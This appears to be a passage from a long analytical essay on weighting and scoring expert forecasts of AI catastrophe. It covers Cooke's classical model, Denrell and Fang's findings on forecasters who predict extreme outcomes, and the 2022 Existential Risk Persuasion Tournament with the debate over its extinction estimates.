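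Colson and Cooke later analysed 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, each with four to 21 experts and seven to 17 seed questions. They set the weights on 80% of the questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every such split. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 panels, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equally good. Its combined score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weighting, down from 3.36 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. The ratio ranged from more than seven in one panel to less than half in another.

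Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, it had about twice the information of equal weighting but only about 75% of its statistical accuracy. Performance weighting scores higher when the two measures are multiplied, and it may be the better choice for many engineering purposes. Someone worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer the wider ranges, because ruling out something that then happens would be much more harmful. The test of accuracy is also weak when a panel has ten seed questions, since only two are left for testing. Both answers would fall inside the ranges 81% of the time if the ranges covered 90% of cases, and 49% of the time if they covered only 70%.

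In one real-estate study, the analysts could look up the answers to the real questions a year later. Those questions were about rents for an investment firm's own properties, and they were unusually similar to the seed questions, which were about office rents in large Dutch cities. In Cooke's split-half test of this study, weights based on the first half of the questions earned a combined score of 0.24 on the second half, compared with 0.03 for equal weights.

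### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have long known that a simple average of forecasts often does better than an average with weights estimated from past errors, even though the best possible weights can't do worse than equal ones. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. Clemen had reviewed the evidence for it in 1989, which may explain his suspicion of Cooke's weights.

A calculation with two forecasters illustrates the usual explanation. Suppose their errors are independent and average out to zero, with a variance of 1 for the first forecaster and 1.5 for the second. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the best weights would reduce the variance by only 4%.

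In practice she has to estimate the weights from past errors. If her weight for the first forecaster differs from 60% by d, the error variance rises by 2.5d². Equal weights have d = 0.1, so her estimate helps only if it typically comes within ten percentage points of 60%. If the errors follow a bell curve, estimating the weights takes the error variance to these averages:

| Past questions used | Estimated weights | Equal weights |
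|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| 20 | 0.628 | 0.625 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.625 |

She needs more than 20 past questions to beat a method that requires none, and more still if there are many forecasters to weight.

When forecasters differ greatly in skill, estimated weights do much better than equal weights. If the second forecaster's variance is 9 instead of 1.5, equal weights give a combined variance of 2.5, while weights estimated from only ten questions give less than 1. This probably explains much of the success of Cooke's method. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 panels were statistically accurate, so there was a lot to gain from identifying them. In the 2017 study, too, performance weighting did best on new questions in panels whose best expert had a high accuracy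 score.

The same reasoning suggests caution with very short tests. Cooke found that removing one of ten seed questions commonly changes the weighted combination's accuracy score by a factor of two or three. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Clemen thought the method probably needs more than ten seed questions. When several competent forecasters have only ten resolved questions each, equal weights are safer. But ten questions are enough to justify giving a forecaster less weight if six of the true answers fell outside that person's 90% ranges.

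### Seed questions about AI

Cooke and Goossens require that there be measurements that bear on the real question, even if nobody can measure the quantity itself. The toxicity of a chemical for humans qualifies, because there are data on other species. General-knowledge questions from an almanac don't make good seed questions, since studies have found that performance on them doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. If no suitable seed questions exist, Cooke and Goossens advise the analyst to settle for something else, such as a survey of the range of opinion.

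Questions about AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do) can serve as test questions for some purposes. An analyst could ask experts to predict the best score on a test of hacking skill six months from now, then use their accuracy to weight their forecasts for two years from now. The case for using benchmark questions to weight forecasts of catastrophe is much weaker, because those forecasts also depend on what AI systems would do with their abilities and whether people could stop them. Someone could predict every benchmark correctly and be wrong about both. Poor performance on benchmark questions is still a reason to doubt an expert's confidence on harder ones, so these questions seem more useful for identifying experts to discount than experts to believe.

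Even good seed questions test only the probabilities that experts state. An expert with a perfect score on 5% and 95% values could still be wrong by a factor of ten about an event she puts at 0.1%. The volcanologists faced this problem in 1997, when they had to judge the chance of an eruption about 100 times more intense than the largest so far, which had no precedent on Montserrat. They didn't rule it out, but questions about past evacuations couldn't show whose estimate was best.

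Benchmark questions are also likely to be correlated, but Cooke's accuracy score assumes they are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score because of one anomaly that affects several questions. In the extreme case, ten questions all depend on the pace of AI progress and all ten answers fall in the same range, so the expert scores at most 0.0012, however well calibrated she is. One time in ten, that range is one of the outer ones, and her score is less than one in a trillion. An analyst can allow for this by lowering the power of the test, but that gives overconfident experts more weight.

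No AI risk elicitation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used Cooke's weights. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) comes fairly close. It breaks a risk into parameters, links each to a measure of AI capability, and asks experts how the parameter would change as capability rises. The experts get simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning, but the method uses a different procedure, IDEA, in which people estimate, discuss and then revise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge. It adds that groups of human experts diverge so much that even their estimates are an uncertain baseline for judging AI systems that might replace them.

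*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. With five seed questions per subject, the panel got 85.9% right, compared with 86.5% under a rival scheme called global weighting. With fifty, it got 87.4% right, compared with 86.8% under global weighting. Seed questions are easy to get in this setting, and they come from the same benchmark as the questions used to score the panel.

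## Economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes

Cooke's analyst chooses the seed questions before seeing anyone's answers, but reputations for foresight usually form after a disaster, when journalists look for people who predicted it. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust, an oil shock and a nasty recession. As Keohane recounts in *That guy who called the big one?* (2011), the audience took him for a crank, and his predictions came true about a year later. Someone choosing a forecaster of AI will meet people with similar reputations, such as a researcher known for foreseeing a breakthrough years before anyone else.

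Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can be a sign of poor judgement. They tested this claim on professional economists.

### The Wall Street Journal survey

Twice a year, the *Wall Street Journal* collected forecasts of figures such as inflation and interest rates from about 50 economists. Christina Fang and Jerker Denrell gathered data from seven consecutive surveys, according to the podcast Freakonomics. According to a critical post on the investors' website Daily Speculations, the surveys ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and a forecast or outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. If the economists expected inflation of 2% on average, an outcome of 2.5% would count, so most of the extreme outcomes were probably surprises rather than catastrophes.

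Denrell and Fang calculated how often each economist made an extreme forecast when the outcome was extreme. Across the 50 economists, this rate had a correlation of 0.53 with average error (95% interval about 0.3 to 0.7), so those who correctly predicted more extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, also had the worst record in the survey. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists. The most accurate economists stayed closest to conventional wisdom, which agrees with the Good Judgment Project's finding about closeness to the crowd.

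Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who came first in the last survey because he had predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. Sohn had visited a Californian clothing company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and he concluded that people must have money to spend. In the two surveys before that, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The critic on Daily Speculations objects that three years is a short period and that the result follows almost automatically from the measure, since anyone whose forecasts are often far from the average will predict some surprises correctly and also make large errors. The second point is true, but it is also why a correct extreme forecast deserves less credit than it gets. The short period seems the more serious problem, because seven surveys can contain only a few independent surprises. One unexpected rise in interest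 rates could have given the same person several correct forecasts at once.

### Why overreaction catches extremes

Denrell and Fang derive their result from a formal model. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who consider all the available information seldom predict them. Those who overreact to a single signal often predict them, as Fang explains in *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, an article from her business school, NYU Stern.

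An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose inflation follows a bell curve around its usual rate, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A year counts as extreme if inflation is more than 1.645 points above the usual rate, which happens one year in 20. Every forecaster sees a clue, such as the sales of expensive jeans, equal to inflation's true departure from its usual rate plus noise with three times the variance of that departure. The forecast of the departure with the smallest expected squared error is then 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, of the clue. An overreacting forecaster predicts a departure equal to the whole clue.

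| | Forecasts a quarter of the clue | Forecasts the whole clue |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme years correctly predicted | 0.6% | 59% |
| Extreme forecasts that come true | 56% | 14% |
| Average squared error | 0.75 | 3.0 |

The overreacting forecaster predicts most of the extreme years, but would have a lower average squared error, 1.0, by ignoring the clue and always forecasting the usual rate. The clue still contains information, because the chance of an extreme year is 14% when this forecaster predicts one, instead of 5%. A deliberator who knew the forecaster's habits could divide every forecast by four and do as well as the careful forecaster. She would need to see the unsuccessful forecasts too in order to learn those habits.

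The paper also reports two laboratory experiments whose results fit the model. Denrell says participants who made wild predictions that came true were remembered for them, but were on average the worst predictors. He thinks personality explains the wild predictions in the laboratory, while commentators outside it also want to please television audiences.

### Ninety careful forecasters and ten reckless ones

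The same inference works for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose 90 careful forecasters each predict a crash in 2% of years and ten reckless ones in 50% of years, and none of them has any insight into when crashes come. When a crash does come, an average of 1.8 careful forecasters (90 × 0.02) and 5 reckless ones (10 × 0.5) will have predicted it. About 74% of those who predicted it are therefore reckless, although reckless forecasters are only a tenth of the profession. Among those who correctly predict two crashes in a row, almost 99% are reckless.

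In this example, 74% of the people who predict a crash are reckless, whether or not the crash happens. Those who predict one in a quiet year don't get interviewed, but they are just as likely to be reckless, so the crash itself is no evidence about the forecasters.

High stakes can be a reason to prepare for a crash every year, but not to trust a reckless forecaster. Suppose crashes come in 5% of years, and preparing for one costs 1 and prevents all the damage. Suppose also that the forecaster predicts a crash in half of all years, at random. If an unprepared crash costs 10, the average yearly cost is 0.5 for never preparing, 1 for always preparing, and 0.75 for preparing when the forecaster predicts a crash. If an unprepared crash costs 100, the figures are 5, 1 and 3. Following the forecaster is never the cheapest option, because the warnings are unrelated to the crashes.

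All this fails if some forecasters do have insight into extremes. Replace five of the careful forecasters with people who predict 80% of crashes and raise a false alarm in only 2% of the other years:

| | Number | Expected to have predicted the crash | Of these, at most one false alarm in ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 85 | 1.7 | 1.67 |
| Reckless | 10 | 5.0 | 0.05 |
| Insightful | 5 | 4.0 | 3.94 |

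Someone who predicted the crash now has a 37% chance of being insightful, up from 5%, so the famous success is evidence of skill after all. The person is still more likely to be reckless. A list of their forecasts for ten quiet years nearly rules out recklessness and raises the chance of insight to about 70%. They could still be a careful forecaster who got lucky, and more quiet years can't settle that, because careful and insightful forecasters raise equally few false alarms. A second correct crash prediction would raise the chance of insight to 98%, but crashes happen in only 5% of years, so the average wait for another is 20 years.

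Denrell goes further, saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all and that even two are probably a fluke. That holds where hardly anyone has insight, as may be true of predicting inflation three years running, but his data can't show that it holds everywhere. He makes an exception for Nate Silver, who correctly predicted the winner in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election. He says Silver's predictions were much like other people's, but more precise.

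### Scoring only the disasters

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Three years later a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The scientists were eventually acquitted, but the case gave other seismologists a reason to issue more warnings. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses it as an example of how judging forecasts only after a catastrophe makes always predicting calamity a worthwhile strategy.

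Proper scores offer no protection against this. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p, and the organiser scores only the occasions on which the event happens. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)²,

which is best at p = 1, whatever she believes. A milder version of the practice counts every occasion but gives those with the event k times the weight. She then does best by stating

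p = kq / (kq + 1 − q).

If a score counts events ten times as much as non-events, a forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance gets her best expected score by reporting 9.2%. Lerch and colleagues cite the general result that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

Their simulation shows how far the rankings can change. They drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve and compared three forecasts. The perfect forecast uses everything knowable in advance about each outcome. The unconditional forecast uses only the long-run average and spread. The extremist forecast uses the same information as the perfect one but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every prediction. Each forecast's score is the Brier score for its stated probability that the outcome will fall below a threshold, added up over all possible thresholds. Lower scores are better.

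| Forecast | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All outcomes, high thresholds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

On the highest 5% of outcomes, the deliberately wrong forecast scores better than the perfect one. The logarithmic score gives the same reversal. When outcomes are so predictable that the available information almost determines them, the perfect forecast scores better even on the extreme cases. AI catastrophe is presumably close to unpredictable, which is when judging forecasters by disasters alone is most misleading.

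The last column shows the remedy, a threshold-weighted score. The organiser decides in advance which thresholds matter, then scores every occasion on them, including uneventful ones. Suppose forecasters state each year the chance that AI systems will cause damage of more than $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. A cautious forecaster says 4%, 2% and 1%, and an alarmist says 60%, 50% and 40%. In a year with damage of $20 billion, the cautious forecaster's Brier scores total 1.88 and the alarmist's total 0.57, so the alarmist looks much better. In a year with less than $1 billion, the totals are 0.002 and 0.77. Over 25 years with one such disaster, the cautious forecaster's total is about 1.9 and the alarmist's about 19.

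Threshold weighting still rewards honest forecasts, but it doesn't add evidence. In the table it barely separates the perfect forecast from the unconditional one. Lerch and colleagues also tested how often different scores detect the better of two forecasts when only about five observations fall in the extreme range. For the most extreme thresholds, the ordinary logarithmic score did much better than the weighted ones. They attribute this to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that no test between two fully specified hypotheses is more powerful than one based on the likelihood ratio. Anyone who can compute likelihood ratios over a forecaster's whole record therefore has little to gain from a special score for disasters.

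### Prizes for first place

In the earlier example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster exaggerated to beat a single rival, and the pressure to exaggerate can be even stronger with many rivals. Suppose 100 people enter a one-question contest, and all believe the event has a 10% chance. If 90 say 0% and ten say 100%, each has a 1% chance of the prize, assuming that tied winners draw lots. Anyone who switches to an honest 10% cannot win, because someone else will be closer to the truth whatever happens. If the event occurs, the winner will be one of the ten who said 100%, although they knew no more than the other 90.

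Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to maximise their chance of winning report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Adding questions reduces the role of luck, but *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that consistent exaggeration can survive in contests with more questions, contrary to forecasters' common assumption that more questions restore honesty. The paper also identifies conditions under which reports stay close to the truth.

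Exaggeration also wastes effort. Witkowski and colleagues quote a contestant who built one model of who would win each game and another of what rivals were likely to submit, then optimised his entry against both. The time he spent on the second model did not make his forecasts more accurate.

Denrell chose the *Wall Street Journal* survey partly because he thought its economists had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But the economists knew they would be ranked and that the newspaper might report how the winner had done it, which gave them some reason to make bold predictions. Pension fund managers, by contrast, often want to stay close to their peers, the economist Steven Levitt points out on Freakonomics, because nobody can blame them much for a mistake that everyone made. Forecasters can therefore agree with the consensus to protect themselves, as well as because they are skilled.

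### Asking for the whole list

Levitt says his mother predicted a stock market crash every year and was right twice in 15 years. Looking only at the crash years would show that she predicted both crashes, but only 13% of all her predictions came true. Lerch and colleagues explain that grouping occasions by forecast, as in the 13% figure, is sound because it doesn't penalise an honest forecaster, unlike grouping them by outcome.

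A deliberator should therefore ask for all of a forecaster's predictions, with their dates, and check how well calibrated they are. Forecasters have little reason to report their failures, and as Levitt observes, hardly anyone else gains by collecting them. Critics who do collect them may pick only the worst, so their lists can't replace a full record. Without a full record, one famous success is better evidence of boldness than of accuracy.

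The list should include the probabilities as well as the topics. If Levitt's mother had given a crash a 13% chance each year, she would have been perfectly calibrated, and none of the 13 years without a crash would have been a false alarm.

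## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

A forecasting tournament can supply the complete list of predictions that individual forecasters seldom provide. All participants answer the same questions by the same date, and the organisers keep the wrong predictions as well as the right ones. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It produced the medians of 0.38% and 3% for human extinction through AI. The institute scored the first of the tournament's questions in 2025.

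### Four rounds of forecasting

The tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate or existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts reverse the two figures.

The tournament's designers added debate and persuasion to the forecasting because the usual format suits existential risk badly. As they had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and near-term events that could stand in for distant ones are hard to find.

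Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team to argue and revise again. In the last round, the merged teams read one another's written reasoning and could revise once more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59 questions and says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. The institute's count of 172 is probably higher because many questions covered several dates. According to the call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the forecast horizons ran from under three years to more than thirty.

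The organisers could eventually score short-range forecasts against outcomes. For the other questions, participants also predicted each other's forecasts, and the organisers scored them on the accuracy of those predictions, a method called intersubjective scoring. The institute paid bonuses to participants who predicted the others well and wrote persuasive explanations.

### What the two groups predicted

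The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The table combines medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) with figures that readers quoted in the discussion below it:

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
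|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The institute says the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the experts' extinction estimate is between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for both risks. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. So part of the gap on AI may come from a general tendency to see the world as fragile or robust, rather than from anything either group knew about AI.

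Forecasts also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the quartiles for extinction through AI. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less, which is below the median superforecaster's figure. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the graph. A deliberator therefore learns rather little about a person's forecast from knowing that the person is an AI expert.

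The experts were also not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard preventing extinction as a priority. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone.

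The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This was a personal opinion, and even an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand.

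### Four months without agreement

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the original hope that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute judgement, and the two groups would converge on good predictions. Hardly anyone changed their forecasts. If both groups had adopted the geometric mean of their two medians, they would have finished at about 1.1% for extinction through AI.

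Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed each clue by the laws of probability, but is less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when feedback was less likely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI systems surpass people would make the same pattern of forecasts even without bias.

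Participants also blamed the format. One recalled that feedback from teammates, a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, often took more than a week, by which time he or she had forgotten the details. Another had changed his mind in many conversations but doubted he had ever done so in a thread of written comments. Live discussion might have brought the groups closer, although the agreement could also have come from social pressure.

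The participants' failure to converge is a problem for a deliberator, because they knew more about each other's reasoning than she is likely to learn and still didn't defer to each other. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, wanted to adopt the aggregate forecast, as he normally does on subjects where he has no strong view, but decided against it. His own probability of an existential catastrophe through AI is 50%, and he noticed that reading the experts' 3% didn't change it. He quotes Scott Alexander's joke that the participants' refusal to update amounts to an expert endorsement of not updating.

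The intersubjective scores appeared to favour the optimists. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. But people commonly assume that others think somewhat as they do, and this could produce the same result without any difference in skill. Suppose the median forecast is 1% and everyone's guess at it is halfway between 1% and their own forecast. Someone whose own forecast is 0.1% guesses 0.55%, which is 0.45 percentage points too low, while someone at 20% guesses 10.5%, which is 9.5 points too high. The pessimist scores much worse, although both assumed to the same degree that others think as they do.

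### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the scores. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. The table shows the probability each gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for secondary-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025:

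| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If we treat each of the four rows as a single event, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Someone who had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

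If the four questions were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but all four depend on how fast AI improved after 2022. With a correlation of 0.3, they would count as about two independent questions, and the ratio would be about 9 to 1. If they were effectively one question asked four times, it would be about 3 to 1. Someone deciding which group to trust on the speed of AI progress should prefer the experts, but by less than 65 to 1.

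The experts' more accurate AI forecasts may reflect a general expectation of rapid progress rather than superior knowledge of technology. They also expected faster change in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

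The groups of participants were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. These rules do well on unlikely events that do not happen and on quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were about one or the other. Always predicting "no tornado" would have done well for Finley for the same reason. The rules don't help with forecasting extinction, because both imply that it will never happen.

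Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend. On short-range questions like these, combining everyone's forecasts therefore improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group could have. Combining forecasts is less helpful on extinction, where the median depends largely on how many people the organisers invited from each group.

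### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute had hoped to use the resolved questions to learn whose long-term estimates to trust. It compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. For every risk, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. The most accurate participants did not cluster at the low or high end of the estimates, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either.

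With 169 people, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.15 to 0.15. Luck in the accuracy scores also pulls the observed correlation towards zero. Under the less favourable of the two assumptions used earlier for the Good Judgment Project (r = 0.05), a score based on 38 independent questions has a reliability of 0.67. The observed correlation would then be 82% of the true one (the square root of 0.67). If the 38 questions carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the reliability is 0.34 and the observed correlation is 59% of the true one. A true correlation of 0.25 could then go undetected. The data are evidence against a strong link between short-run accuracy and a person's position on extinction, but a modest link remains possible.

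A zero correlation could also occur even if skill carried over perfectly. Suppose the right probability of extinction is 1%. Half the accurate forecasters say 0.5% and half say 2%, while half the inaccurate ones say 0.05% and half say 20%. On a logarithmic scale, the average estimate is 1% in both groups, so accuracy has no correlation with the estimate. Yet the accurate forecasters are all within a factor of two of the truth, and the others are all wrong by a factor of 20. Comparing how widely the estimates spread in each group could detect this kind of skill, but a narrow spread might only mean that the accurate forecasters had read the same reports.

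The mix of questions may also have hidden two opposite effects, which could cancel in the total. Questions about unlikely events that didn't happen favoured people who give low probabilities to dramatic outcomes, and presumably to extinction too. Questions about AI benchmarks favoured people who expected rapid progress, who are probably more worried on average.

A forecaster who is wrong about the speed of AI progress isn't necessarily as wrong about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will match human abilities by 2100 and thinks extinction is possible only if it does. If the Olympiad result convinced her that such AI was certain to arrive by then, her estimate of the chance of extinction would double from 0.38% to 0.76%, still only a quarter of the experts' median. Most of her disagreement with the experts is about what would happen after such AI arrives, which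 none of the 38 questions covered.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### The case against using any of the numbers

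Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind but think governments should ignore its estimates of extinction risk. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for extinction risk.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. Its accuracy depends on how closely the past cases resemble the new one. People have proposed comparing extinction through AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

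Another way is to derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by using the relation between size and impact frequency to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones that nobody has seen. No comparable theory exists for technical progress and how governments will respond to it.

That leaves judgement backed by a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe it, because skill at predicting elections gives no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings. They consider extinction through AI similarly far from anything on which forecasters have been scored. The near-zero correlations, published a year later, fit this argument but don't prove it.

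They add the political premise that a state restricting people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and they argue that "trust this forecaster" isn't one. Restricting the release of AI models, for example, would burden companies and researchers who may find the estimates baseless. A private investor doesn't owe others such a justification, so they don't object to her using the same forecasts.

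Their most specific claim is that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly, while G does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that one would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that F would outscore G.

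These enormous numbers depend on an assumption that a tournament removes. In the thought experiment F and G answer different questions, so the difference in their scores comes mostly from luck in which events happened to each. If they answer the same questions, that luck cancels wherever they agree. The expected lead of F per question under the logarithmic score is about ε²/4, where ε is G's floor of 0.01, and the variance of the difference is also about ε²/4. The number of questions needed is then

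1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 110,000.

A similar calculation for the Brier score gives about 80,000 questions. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so an organiser who could select just those would need about 1,100 of them under the logarithmic score.

Exaggeration of small risks is therefore detectable in principle, but existing data are insufficient. Detecting it would take 1,100 resolved questions about rare events, and the tournament had only 38 resolved questions in total. Even with enough questions, they would have to resemble extinction through AI closely enough for forecasting skill to carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds after correcting their arithmetic, mainly because of the example about aliens.

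Some of their other arguments are weaker. They say that the logarithmic score encourages an uncertain forecaster to report a probability near the top of his or her range, because the penalty is infinite if an event forecast as impossible happens. But as they explain in a footnote, a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the mean of the range. The mean isn't an exaggeration, because someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should give the event a probability of about 1%, and anyone insuring against it should use that figure.

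They also say that if one had to trust either group, it should be the superforecasters, because earlier research found that subject experts forecast worse. The 2025 scores don't support this, because the two groups were about equal overall and the experts did better on AI.

A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is a claim about probabilities. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. Suppose a restriction would remove a tenth of the risk, and a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the restriction. The restriction is worth adopting only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1%. A legislator who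 votes against it because of the harm it would do is acting as if the probability were below 1%, whether or not she has written a number down.

### Hickman's defence of stating a number

Within weeks, Molly Hickman, who helped run the tournament and later worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, published a reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She argues that stating a probability of extinction is useful, though she does not claim that anyone has validated one. Her reasons are that words like "negligible" mean different things to different people, that probabilities help us reason about events with no clear precedent, and that they put a forecaster's reputation at stake.

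Her main example is an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, a sceptic who had put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million might move to one in a thousand, while someone more worried, who started at 10%, might move only to 10.2%. The attack would surprise only the sceptic, who had given it a 1% chance, while the worried person had given it 80%.

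The sceptic's numbers can't all be right, however. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a risk of one in 1,000 after it, gives one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's total. To be consistent, the sceptic must start at one in 100,000 or higher, or move to no more than one in 10,000 after the attack. If anything, the error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and that an attack would be worrying. But consistency is a low standard, since the worried person's figures meet it (they imply a 9.2% risk if no attack happens) and could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

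Hickman also points to the Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community's forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers and politicians contradicted one another. The invasion began on 24 February. This shows that forecasters can be useful on an event with few close precedents, but it is a single success that she picked after the fact, and the question resolved in under three months.

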